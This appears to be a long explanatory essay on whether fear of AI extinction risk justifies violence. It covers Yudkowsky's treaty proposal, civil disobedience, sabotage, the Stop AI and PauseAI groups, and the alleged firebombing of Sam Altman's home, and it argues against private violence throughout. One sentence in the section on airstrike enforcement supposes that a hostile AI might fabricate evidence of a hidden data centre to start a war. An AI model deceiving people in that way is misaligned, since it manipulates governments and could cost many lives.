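People who accuse the AI safety movement of favouring violence often cite Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a TIME magazine article about what governments should do. Yudkowsky was responding to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, which called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

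The ban would also apply to countries that had not agreed to it. If one of them built a large cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI was a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange.

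### How it became a "call for violence"

VICE's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, reflects a common reading of Yudkowsky's position. It is blunt but has some basis, because he did rank the two dangers in that order. However, he was referring to the risk that the country attacked might retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike, and wasn't proposing a nuclear attack.

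Other people shortened the proposal to "bombing data centres", a phrase that Yudkowsky says he never used. The phrase leaves out the governments and the treaty, so it could also describe an individual attacking a building, which he opposes.

The claim that he wanted to use nuclear weapons comes from a different source, his appearance on the Bankless podcast shortly before the TIME article. He wondered aloud how the world could reach a point where the United States and China had signed a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. He later withdrew the remark and apologised, explaining that he had been improvising and picturing a world that had already survived, not recommending a policy. Quoting the remark is fair only if the withdrawal is included.

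The dispute over the TIME article revived after the attack on Altman's home. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer who argued that the article was violent rhetoric and had helped create the conditions for the attack. Shapira strongly disagreed. The article's text supports him on what Yudkowsky proposed, which was action by states. Alioto could still be right about its effect, because a frightened reader could remember the airstrike and forget the treaty, but establishing this would take evidence about particular readers. Some supporters of the ban would have left out the most quoted sentences because of this risk.

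### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky restated the proposal in April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The chips needed for advanced AI would go into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear weapons, stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks other governments should warn that they would destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He wants the warning to be plain because wars can start when one government misreads another's intentions, as many people think Saddam Hussein did before invading Kuwait in 1990. He now says there is no reason to use nuclear weapons for this.

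He considers force lawful if people can predict and avoid it because it comes from a few known sources whose rules they can learn. The rules need not be fair. A peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of every harvest suffers an injustice, but still knows how to avoid being attacked.

Under such a treaty, Altman could avoid all force by not building superintelligence. An executive who fears private attackers has no equally simple way to avoid violence. Resigning might satisfy one attacker, but another might want revenge for work already done, and a third might object to data centres.

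A private group could try to pass the test by publishing its own rules, for instance by threatening anyone who trained a model above a certain size. Its violence would then be predictable, as a protection racket's is. But if one group may do this, so may every other, including people who think that delaying AI leads to deaths, and anyone who obeyed one group could become a target for the next. The test therefore needs its short list of sources.

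The table applies the test to several acts that people often confuse.

| Act | Who may suffer harm | Can they predict and avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Police enforce a published AI law | People who break it | Yes, by obeying it |
| States bomb a data centre that defies a ban | People in or near it, and far more if war follows | The government can, but its citizens may not be able to |
| Protesters sit in a company's entrance | Mainly the protesters, who risk arrest, and staff who lose time | Staff usually face delay, not injury |
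| A protester goes on hunger strike | The protester | The protester can stop at any time |
| Someone secretly damages equipment | Owners, workers, customers and rescuers | No |
| Someone attacks an executive | The victim, family, guards and passers-by | No |

The second row shows a weakness in the test. A government that has received a warning can avoid an airstrike, but a technician it orders to work in the building may have no choice. Treaty enforcement can therefore pass the test for governments and fail it for the people who would die, so it needs a stronger justification than predictability.

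### Lawless states and lawful rebels

One reader of the essay couldn't at first see any difference between lawful and unlawful force, then realised that living in Russia was the reason. According to this reader, Russian laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that everybody breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like while claiming to uphold the law. Nobody can reliably avoid such force, even though it comes from a state.

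This is a good objection to treating everything a state does as lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. He partly anticipates it by saying he is describing a high-functioning state, not every actual country. It also matters for an AI ban, since an inspector with vague powers could close one company and spare a friend's. A ban would need precise limits and independent courts to review its enforcement. But the existence of lawless states doesn't make private violence more predictable. The same reader recalls that Russian dissidents before the war in Ukraine generally rejected violence, because the regime was better at it and ordinary people would never have supported them.

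A second commenter points out that force can also be lawful without being state force. In this commenter's view, the legitimacy of Parliament's war against Charles I did not depend on whether Parliament was already part of the state. At his trial in 1649, Charles replied that no earthly power could call a king to account, and England had no established procedure for doing so. If legitimacy required prior legal permission, nobody could lawfully resist a ruler who controlled the courts.

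This example is an exception to any rule that only an existing government may use force. It gives much less support to a lone attacker, who lacks the recognition and the ability to negotiate that matter in the ethics of war. Parliament also debated and published its demands. But its soldiers broke its rules in December 1648, when they excluded the members who wanted to keep negotiating with the king. The remaining members set up the court that condemned him.

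### Coercion, and laws that come too late

Laws and private attacks both work by making people afraid of what will happen if they disobey, but this doesn't make them equivalent. Almost everyone thinks that police may arrest a burglar but that neighbours may not burn down the burglar's house. Someone who calls both "violence" can't object to the arson without also objecting to the arrest.

The same commenter has a stronger point about whether coercion can work globally. Nuclear weapons have no consumer market, but AI earns companies a great deal of money, so they have a strong incentive to evade a ban. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, unless its members use force against the others. Yudkowsky answers that people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons, and that they were wrong. The comparison is encouraging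 but imperfect, because smaller clusters can produce dangerous models as training methods improve. Inspectors would have to monitor more and more computers, so a ban might become more intrusive the longer it lasted.

Yudkowsky's readers also ask what people should do if governments refuse to act, given how much money technology companies can spend on politics. Governments often act only after a disaster or a near miss. One commenter notes that the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the 1988 gas attack on Halabja in Iraq helped to bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the first disaster with superintelligence kills everyone, it will be too late for legislation. The commenter advises having legislation ready in case a smaller incident changes politicians' minds.

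That could fail too, but the failure of one method isn't evidence that another will succeed. Another reader answered that if states treat AI as a military priority, anyone who tried to stop it by force would have to defeat the armed forces of both the United States and China, which is much harder than winning votes in a legislature.

### Is enforcement by airstrike reckless?

A person can reject private violence and still think Yudkowsky's proposed treaty is too dangerous. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* objected that his proposal goes well beyond an enforceable treaty, because it would let states attack countries that had never signed. Most treaties rely on weaker pressure, such as economic sanctions or the threat that other members will also stop complying.

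Critics also doubt that the threat would work. Suppose China told the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes. American leaders would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite further demands. They might then hide their data centres and speed up the research, hoping AI would help defend them. Other countries could react to an American threat in the same way. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the strike, and Iraq then built a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

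False intelligence is another danger. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that the country turned out not to have, and a government could make a similar mistake about a hidden data centre. A hostile AI might even fabricate evidence of one to start a war between its opponents.

These are serious objections, and a treaty with gentler penalties might avoid some of them. Governments frightened enough to threaten war over AI could also cut off a country's supply of chips and spend far more on safety research. Defenders of the proposal reply that governments have long kept strikes on nuclear facilities as an option, and that they may never have to carry out a clear threat. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how it affects both the risk of war and the risk from AI.

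The case for such a treaty can depend heavily on p, unlike the case for a private attack. Suppose the treaty would halve the extinction probability but add a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed one billion people. The war risk would add 50 million expected deaths. The treaty would prevent 415 million expected deaths if p is 10%, which would make it worth the risk by this measure, but only 41.5 million if p is 1%, which would not. These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out all milder ways to enforce a ban. But it shows how two people who both oppose private violence can reasonably disagree about airstrikes if their estimates of p differ.

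### Breaking the law without hurting anyone

Peaceful lawbreaking has a long tradition as an option between lobbying and violence. The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defining it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law" that usually aims to change a law or policy. Those who practice it act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the law in general while breaking it in one case.

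Rawls argues that such protest is normally justified only if it opposes a serious and clear injustice and ordinary political appeals have failed. He also thinks protesters should consider whether disobedience by every group with an equally good claim would undermine respect for the law.

In October 2024 the campaign group Stop AI planned a sit-in at the entrance to OpenAI's office. Beforehand, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), one of the organisers insisted that it would be peaceful and that the group refused to work with anyone who had other plans. Such a sit-in is public and nonviolent, so it fits most of Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, but it is harder to say whether it meets his conditions for justified disobedience. Imposing a risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it looks like a grave injustice. But Rawls mainly had in mind wrongs that most citizens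 can recognise, such as denying a minority the vote, and experts disagree about how large the risk from AI is. Legislators are also still considering bills, so ordinary appeals haven't clearly failed.

How much justification a blockade needs also depends on its purpose. Rawls thought civil disobedience could warn the majority but should not threaten it. The organiser hoped to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to draw public attention, which is close to what Rawls described. But in the same announcement, the organiser also predicted that a small group could stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Protesters who use a blockade to stop the work directly are trying to force a decision on people they haven't persuaded. Such a blockade is still far less serious than hurting anyone, and many admired sit-ins have put economic pressure on businesses,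 but it needs a stronger justification than protest that only tries to persuade.

Candice Delmas thinks Rawls's account is too narrow. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that people sometimes have a duty to resist injustice, and that they may do so through "uncivil" disobedience, which can be secret, evasive, offensive or even violent. An employee who anonymously leaked evidence that an AI company had hidden a dangerous test result would be acting uncivilly in this sense, because they would be hiding from the law instead of accepting punishment, but many people would still approve. But Delmas expects people who resist to respect others' interests, above all in life and bodily integrity, so her defence of uncivil acts doesn't extend to attacking a researcher.

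A hunger strike need not break any law. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded Stop AI, held one outside Anthropic's headquarters. Some people consider the moral pressure of a hunger strike a kind of blackmail, but the striker bears the physical harm and can end the protest by eating. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that unlawful violence could send a similar signal by showing that people are desperate enough to break the law. But a hunger striker shows sincerity by accepting suffering rather than inflicting it on somebody else, and sincerity is not evidence that a forecast about AI is right.

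### What PauseAI and Stop AI allow

The two best-known protest groups disagree about breaking the law. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Participants in its demonstrations accept the *Protesters Code of Conduct*, which rules out physical and verbal aggression and requires them to obey all applicable laws. They also promise to report anyone who breaks the code. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that violence won't solve the underlying problem, the race to build AI.

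Stop AI began in 2024 because its founders, who had been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she "kicked them out". PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's approach to that of British climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion.

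In a written proposal, Stop AI accepts roadblocks and barricades but promises, "We will never turn violent." The group would condemn anyone who did. It also counts damage to property as violence, so its rules forbid sabotage as well as attacks on people. PauseAI rules out sabotage because it is illegal, whether or not it counts as violence.

Both rules have advantages. PauseAI's is easier to apply, since a volunteer can usually find out whether something is legal, and it helps the group work with politicians. Elmore was on her way to a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress at the time of the attack on Altman's home. Civil disobedience can attract more attention with fewer people. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks it is also important "to give people something other than violence to do". She may be right, but illegal protest could also lead some people towards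 more extreme acts, and nobody has measured which effect is larger in this movement.

Stop AI is too optimistic about its prospects. It hopes to bring 3.5% of the population into active protest, because past campaigns that reached that level nearly always succeeded. That would be about 12 million people in the United States, and the 3.5% figure comes mostly from campaigns to overthrow governments. The group's other example is Just Stop Oil, which it credits with persuading Britain's government to stop issuing new oil and gas licences. But Labour had already adopted that policy in opposition, and it is hard to tell how much the blockades contributed. Peaceful protest can still help without reaching 3.5%, but these problems are a reason not to expect quick results.

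### Sabotage as a middle way

Sabotage can look like a compromise to someone who finds protest too weak and killing unthinkable. Its best-known recent defender is Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer on climate politics, in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). Malm writes about fossil fuels, not AI. He accepts that destroying property is a form of violence, but thinks it differs morally from violence against people because objects can't suffer. He argues that property exists to serve human life, so owners lose the right to run a machine when it endangers life on a large scale. He adds that governments have had decades of peaceful warnings about the climate, and that several movements people now admire, including the suffragettes, destroyed property.

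Malm is right that a person matters more than a machine, and most people would break a window to rescue a child from a fire. Some property damage also resembles civil disobedience. In 1980, Christian pacifists in the United States damaged parts of nuclear missiles and then waited for the police to arrest them. They acted openly and threatened nobody, so their protest was very different from a secret attack, although many people would still call it wrong.

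The argument is weaker when applied to AI. Removing part of the AI industry doesn't remove a matching share of the danger, as Yudkowsky's comparison with the coal power station showed. Malm also relies on a long record of failed peaceful efforts, while organised protest against AI is only a few years old. His claim about admired movements is also disputed, because a movement can win despite its saboteurs.

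It is also hard to keep sabotage from turning into violence against people. The Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, are famous for breaking machines. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Parliament responded in 1812 by making machine-breaking punishable by death. In April that year, defenders of a Yorkshire mill fatally shot two attackers, and later that month Luddites murdered William Horsfall, the owner of another mill. Owners defend their property and saboteurs prepare for resistance, so both sides can end up armed even if neither wanted to kill.

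Saboteurs can also kill people they didn't intend to harm. In August 1970 opponents of the Vietnam War bombed a building at the University of Wisconsin because it housed a mathematics centre funded by the US Army. They attacked at night, when they expected the building to be empty. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who was working late and had nothing to do with the centre. Even saboteurs who intend to damage only property put strangers at risk, because they can't be certain that nobody is there.

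The public may not accept the distinction between property and people either. A fairly small number of arsons and similar acts brought the word "ecoterrorist" into common use, although most environmentalists have never damaged anything. An AI campaigner who defended sabotage would have to explain to frightened employees why a fire at their workplace was not an attack on them, and the employees could not know whether the next one would start while they were inside.

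## Two cases from 2025 and 2026

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside the office. WIRED reported that day that, according to an internal message, a man from Stop AI had expressed interest in physically harming employees. Stop AI soon named him as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders, and said it had already expelled him.

### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

According to Stop AI, Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing to give him access to the group's money. He had also renounced nonviolence, and the member feared that he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and treats the assault as an allegation. Stop AI kept Kirchner away from the money and told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety. Members who met him later on the day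 of the alleged assault say he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done.

They were in touch with him until Thursday evening. On Friday morning they found his home unlocked and no sign of him. Stop AI then took steps to alert security staff at the major American AI companies, and published a statement to warn anyone else who might be in danger. At least one other AI safety advocate also phoned companies to warn them.

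It is well established that Kirchner disappeared and that people who knew him were frightened enough to call the police, but not that he ever meant to attack anyone. Someone on a police radio channel said the suspect may have bought weapons. Stop AI, however, had not believed that Kirchner had a weapon or the means to get one, and it knew of no specific threat. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the group in April 2026.

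Nobody knows what reasoning he followed either, so this is a poor example of the expected-value argument. The little he had said in public was partly about losing a sense of purpose, which a person can fear without expecting anyone to die. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, he said that he would find life not worth living if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and took over their jobs.

Kirchner's friends were also afraid for him. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* describes how Hall, who goes by Yakko, spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys, worried that Kirchner might turn to violence or come to harm.

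The episode damaged the cause even though nobody at an AI company was hurt. Earlier that month, a member of the activists' defence team had served Sam Altman on stage with a subpoena for a planned trial over arrests at OpenAI's headquarters. Members told SFGATE that the subpoena lapsed because Kirchner missed a court date when it was due to be discussed. PauseAI US, which had held one protest with Kirchner before Stop AI existed, had to distance itself publicly from the group.

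### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home, setting fire to the top of a gate. *Criminal Complaint* (2026), by the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos, accuses Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. It alleges that less than 90 minutes later Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place. OpenAI said that a shooting two days after the firebombing was unrelated.

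Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm for the second charge. California's charges are heavier. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight, including two counts of attempted murder and one of attempted arson. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, alleges that he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard, and said the state charges carry 19 years to life.

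He has pleaded not guilty in the state case. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. The call is too little evidence to conclude that he had an accomplice.

On 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August after the defence asked for more time (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. So as of July, no court had ruled on whether he did what prosecutors allege, and the law presumes him innocent.

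The two sides disagree about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he is autistic and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Jenkins said in April that there was no evidence of mental illness, and described "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". In June his lawyers were seeking diversion, which in California can let a defendant receive treatment in place of an ordinary prosecution. The court heard in July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him, but Ward said that month that they were not pursuing diversion for the time being.

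A journalist who interviewed him in late January for a Longview Investigations podcast thought he seemed earnest and cogent. That is weak evidence about his mental state in April, since a person can become psychotic within weeks. People can also plan carefully while severely ill, so signs of planning don't rule out illness.

### What he seems to have argued

Altman at first linked the attack to a critical New Yorker profile of him published days earlier. The profile may have affected the timing, but it can't explain a fear of AI that Moreno-Gama had been writing about for months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), whose headline treats the accusation as proved, reports that Moreno-Gama published six long online posts between January and March. In one of them he compared building superintelligence to inviting conquest by a more advanced civilisation, and complained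 that a few insecure men had made the choice for everybody. He then praised warriors who will kill for an idea and martyrs who will die for one.

Police say they also found a three-part document on him. As Villalobos summarises it, its author uses the first part to attack AI executives, say that he has killed or tried to kill Altman, and encourage others to commit similar crimes. He explains that he had to go first to show that he meant what he said. The second part is about what he describes as impending human extinction. The third is a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to treat his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself.

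In the published passages, he never weighs the deaths an attack would prevent against the harm it would do. He seems to have been so sure of extinction that he saw no need to estimate p, and he gives no figure for the change in risk.

The January interview suggests that he would have struggled to produce a favourable one. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because removing one person would not make much difference, which is the replacement argument. If the allegations are true, he still attacked Altman about ten weeks later.

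The document suggests another way the attack could matter, which is that other people might copy it. That depends on how many would, and when the interviewer asked about this too, he doubted that many people would do it. Even if they did, each of them would be another frightened person acting on their own judgement, and the backlash would probably grow with every attack. So on his own stated beliefs, the attack had a small chance of success, and he doesn't seem to have accounted for the chance of making things worse.

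The rest of the argument is looser than a calculation and draws on several other ideas. Someone who admires the warrior and the martyr as models of courage may think an attack noble whether or not it works. He meant to prove his sincerity by going first, but that is different from reducing the risk. The talk of redemption treats Altman as a sinner, which belongs to an argument for punishment.

Expected value may still have played a part. People can absorb the idea that the stakes are enormous, and feel that any act is therefore proportionate, without doing a calculation. Villalobos included only what was needed to justify an arrest, so the unpublished parts of the document may contain more reasoning. If the defence is right about psychosis, the writings may be a poor guide to why the defendant acted. But whether or not he was calculating, what he published lacks the same premise, an explanation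 of how an attack would make extinction less likely.

Some of the moral objections don't depend on that premise. One of the attempted murder charges concerns a guard, who was not building AI. Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would discourage another attack on the house. Even someone who thinks Altman is gravely responsible for endangering the world has no case against the guard or the child.

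### What he told other people beforehand

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages there and had no other involvement with the group. In early December 2025 he wrote that midnight was close and that it was time to act. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

A warning was a reasonable response to that message on its own. Campaigners often say that time is running out when they want people to come to a march, and PauseAI judged the message to be ambiguous. After the attack, PauseAI banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does with banned users, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. Any group that runs a forum could avoid that mistake by saving a copy of messages before deleting them.

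He also used Stop AI's server, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Reporters from Longview Investigations saw the question and messaged him privately to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in doing to technology executives what Luigi Mangione is accused of doing to the head of a health insurance company, who was killed in 2024. But in the interview that followed, he declined to comment on whether people should stop extinction by any means necessary. He said he disagreed with what Mangione had done, though he found it interesting that so many people had excused it.

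PauseAI's moderators, the users of Stop AI's server and the reporters each saw different signs. The private message was by far the most alarming, and the moderators could not see it. Nobody had all the signs together in January, so the warning was less obvious then than it looks after an arrest.

### Why it is worth reporting a threat

Lone attackers often tell somebody. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied people who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone, and found that in most cases others knew beforehand about the person's grievance or extreme beliefs, and often about the intention to act. Someone who attacks alone may still have friends, relatives or online acquaintances who could notice that something is wrong.

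The finding is about what attackers said before they attacked, so it doesn't show that most people who say such things will attack. If one in 500 people who express an interest in hurting an AI executive would really try it, someone who reported all 500 would be wrong about 499 of them.

Reporting can still be right, because a false alarm usually leads to an unpleasant conversation, while a missed warning can end in a death. But a police visit can go badly for a person in a mental health crisis, so anyone who makes a report should mention what they know about the person's health. Vague despair about AI calls more for a friend's attention than for the police. An explicit wish to hurt someone is more serious, especially if the person has also given up on nonviolence or tried to get a weapon. Whoever hears it should save the messages and tell the police, or call the emergency number if the danger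 could be immediate.

Stop AI had to decide whether to report one of its own founders. It had reasons to keep quiet, since the news was bound to embarrass a group that had promised never to turn violent, and he might have been harmless. If he was, the warnings gave OpenAI's staff an anxious afternoon and did some damage to the group's reputation. Members could not have known in advance whether he was dangerous, so they were right to report him even if he never intended to hurt anyone.

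Expelling or banning a person is harder to judge. It protects other members and makes the rules clear, but it may also cut the person off from the people most able to argue with them or notice a change in them. PauseAI warned after the April attack that people with legitimate fears and no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone and without support. PauseAI has an interest in saying this because it offers such an outlet, but the warning is sensible. Stop AI's members expelled Kirchner and kept talking to him for a few days, but he still disappeared.

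### How police and companies responded

Three days after the attack, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California quoted US attorney Craig Missakian as promising to treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that its purpose was to change public policy or coerce officials (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The Associated Press quoted the promise without the condition. The omission matters because opponents of the AI safety movement can use an established act of terrorism against it much more effectively than a prosecutor's conditional statement.

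Police agencies have since begun to use a broader label, "anti-tech extremism", for violent opposition to AI, according to MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label*. The article summarises reporting by WIRED, which obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports on hostility to technology from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The agencies' use of this label resembles the securitisation that opponents of violence had predicted.

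But the attack on Altman's home can't be the only cause, and may not be the main one. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 bullets into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who supported a proposed data centre, and left a note objecting to data centres. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes both incidents. The centre, which studies security threats, had warned in November 2025 that violent hostility to AI was spreading online.

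Its analysts also found that most of the anger was about electricity bills, pollution, lost jobs, the concentration of wealth and officials who didn't seem to care, and had little to do with extinction. A small but growing number of comments were violent. After the April attack, some people posted support for the accused, though far fewer than had cheered the killing of the insurance executive. "Anti-tech extremism" therefore covers people with very different beliefs, and answering the expected-value argument would not calm someone angry about a data centre next door.

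Researchers have proposed several explanations for the hostility. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that AI is creating social conditions in which political violence has emerged before. People face rapid change and often can't tell who is responsible for a harmful decision. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that people become desperate when they hear that AI is both disruptive and inevitable. This is plausible, since someone who believes that nothing can stop AI is close to believing they have nothing left to lose. AI companies could therefore help a little by talking less as though the future were already settled. By October, Washington's policy institutes were also studying the subject. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New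 Source of Terrorism?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

The few incidents recorded so far were carried out by people with no known connection to one another. HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* takes the threat seriously but cautions that the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco don't prove that a unified movement exists or that everyone who dislikes AI is dangerous.

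Companies have spent more on protection. SpaceX, which also develops AI, disclosed that it had paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, twice as much as two years before, and AlterNet reports that major AI firms are hiring experts in national security and counterterrorism. The SpaceX figure is for the year before it filed to go public, so that increase probably began before the April attack. Musk is also politically divisive and would need guards even if he had never built an AI model. Anthropic was reported in September to be developing a system to track its opponents, but that too may not have been a response to the attack.

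Civil-liberties critics question whether agencies and companies can tell a violent person from an angry one. Someone who campaigns against surveillance, organises workers or opposes a data centre may use much the same language as someone planning an attack, but only the person planning the attack has done anything that justifies an investigation. Mauro Lubrano, the researcher on anti-technology extremism, also warns against repeating the mistakes governments made with other kinds of extremism. Researchers fear that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more of them towards violence, though nobody has tested that prediction on AI activists. Surveillance could also discourage people from reporting a worrying friend if they expected the police to investigate the whole group.

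Activists who break the law peacefully have faced punishment too. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI went to jail in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Police had been arresting people for locking those doors since at least February 2025, before the firebombing, and anyone who practises civil disobedience expects the courts to punish it. Her jailing is therefore not good evidence of a crackdown after the attack.

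### Did the attack slow AI down?

There is no good evidence that the attack slowed the industry. OpenAI was still almost level with the leading company in the autumn, and its rivals kept releasing new models. We can't rule out a short delay, because nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without the attack. A security review might have delayed some team at OpenAI by a few days. If so, the delay was too small for outsiders to detect, which is roughly what we would expect from the replacement argument, given that the attack injured nobody and burned part of a gate.

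Members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence five months after the attack. A defender of violence might cite this as a political benefit, but the order of events alone can't show that the attack helped. Jacob Coxon's widely read warning is a likelier influence because it appeared in the same month as the proposal, though timing doesn't prove that either. Political damage from the attack is just as hard to show, since any legislators who avoided AI safety groups after April would probably have done so quietly.

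## Does believing in extinction risk commit a person to violence?

Most people meet the argument for violence as an accusation. Somebody says that AI may kill everyone, and somebody else replies that a person who really believed that would be attacking AI companies instead of talking. This is the charge of inconsistency:

1. Anyone who truly believed that AI could cause extinction would use violence to stop it.
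2. You don't use violence.
3. So you don't truly believe it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A critic can also keep premise 1 and accept that the belief is sincere, in which case the believer looks like a danger to everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a trap, because critics can treat believers who support violence as horrible people who must be stopped and dismiss those who reject it as frauds. Both accusations depend on premise 1.

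### From a forum question to a taunt

The LessWrong user who asked *why is violence against ai labs a taboo* said in replies to the answers that refusing to discuss the subject seemed inconsistent with believing in a high risk of extinction, though the user wasn't recommending violence. This early version of the charge already relied on the expected-value argument, since the user reasoned that if doom is close to certain, anything that prevents or slows it is worth doing.

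One answerer asked the same question about ethical vegans, who think factory farming is an atrocity. Hardly any of them attack farmers, yet few people conclude that vegans secretly approve of factory farms. Another answerer warned that anyone who openly advocates violence accepts a rule under which their opponents may attack them. A third predicted that in a conflict like the Troubles in Northern Ireland, each side would build AI for war and stop caring whether it was safe.

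In a later note on LessWrong, a writer who fears extinction called the charge infuriating, because it turns a conversation about AI into one about the speaker's honesty. But the writer also saw some sense in it. Ideas that drive people to drastic acts are dangerous, so people who haven't absorbed them may reject them on sight, much as an immune system attacks anything that resembles a germ. The writer thought this was a false alarm, since most people who absorb the whole set of ideas about AI risk don't become violent. That seems a fair account of why decent people make the charge. Someone who has never studied AI is right to be wary of a stranger who predicts the end of the world, but that is a reason to check the prediction, and people often use the charge to avoid checking it.

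The tone became much harsher after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. One post that Mowshowitz collected calls believers cowards for refusing to be violent, and another asks Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why she doesn't bomb a data centre. The charge returned in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, reports that some people thought Coxon's claim about his colleagues' fears had to be false, because anyone with such fears would be bombing data centres instead of posting. Others looked for a commercial motive, including Tenbarge (2026), who in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* blamed a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic.

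### A movement with no limit?

The strongest version of the critics' argument concerns ethics and doesn't question anyone's sincerity. Dossier asks what the campaign groups will do if coalition-building fails, democracy proves too slow and the companies keep releasing new models. A strict utilitarian may refuse to attack anyone today because an attack would do more harm than good. But that refusal depends on a judgement about the facts, and if the facts changed, utilitarianism would require the attack. Other people can't inspect that judgement, so they face the risk that the utilitarian will revise it.

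This is right about strict utilitarians. A person who cares only about results can't rule out any act in advance, and even the firm rules that Mill and Hare defended depend on people being bad at calculating consequences. But strict utilitarians lack a limit on what they may do because of their utilitarianism, not because of their belief about AI. A strict utilitarian who worried about pandemics would have the same problem, while somebody who accepts moral constraints can think extinction is 95% likely and still refuse to kill.

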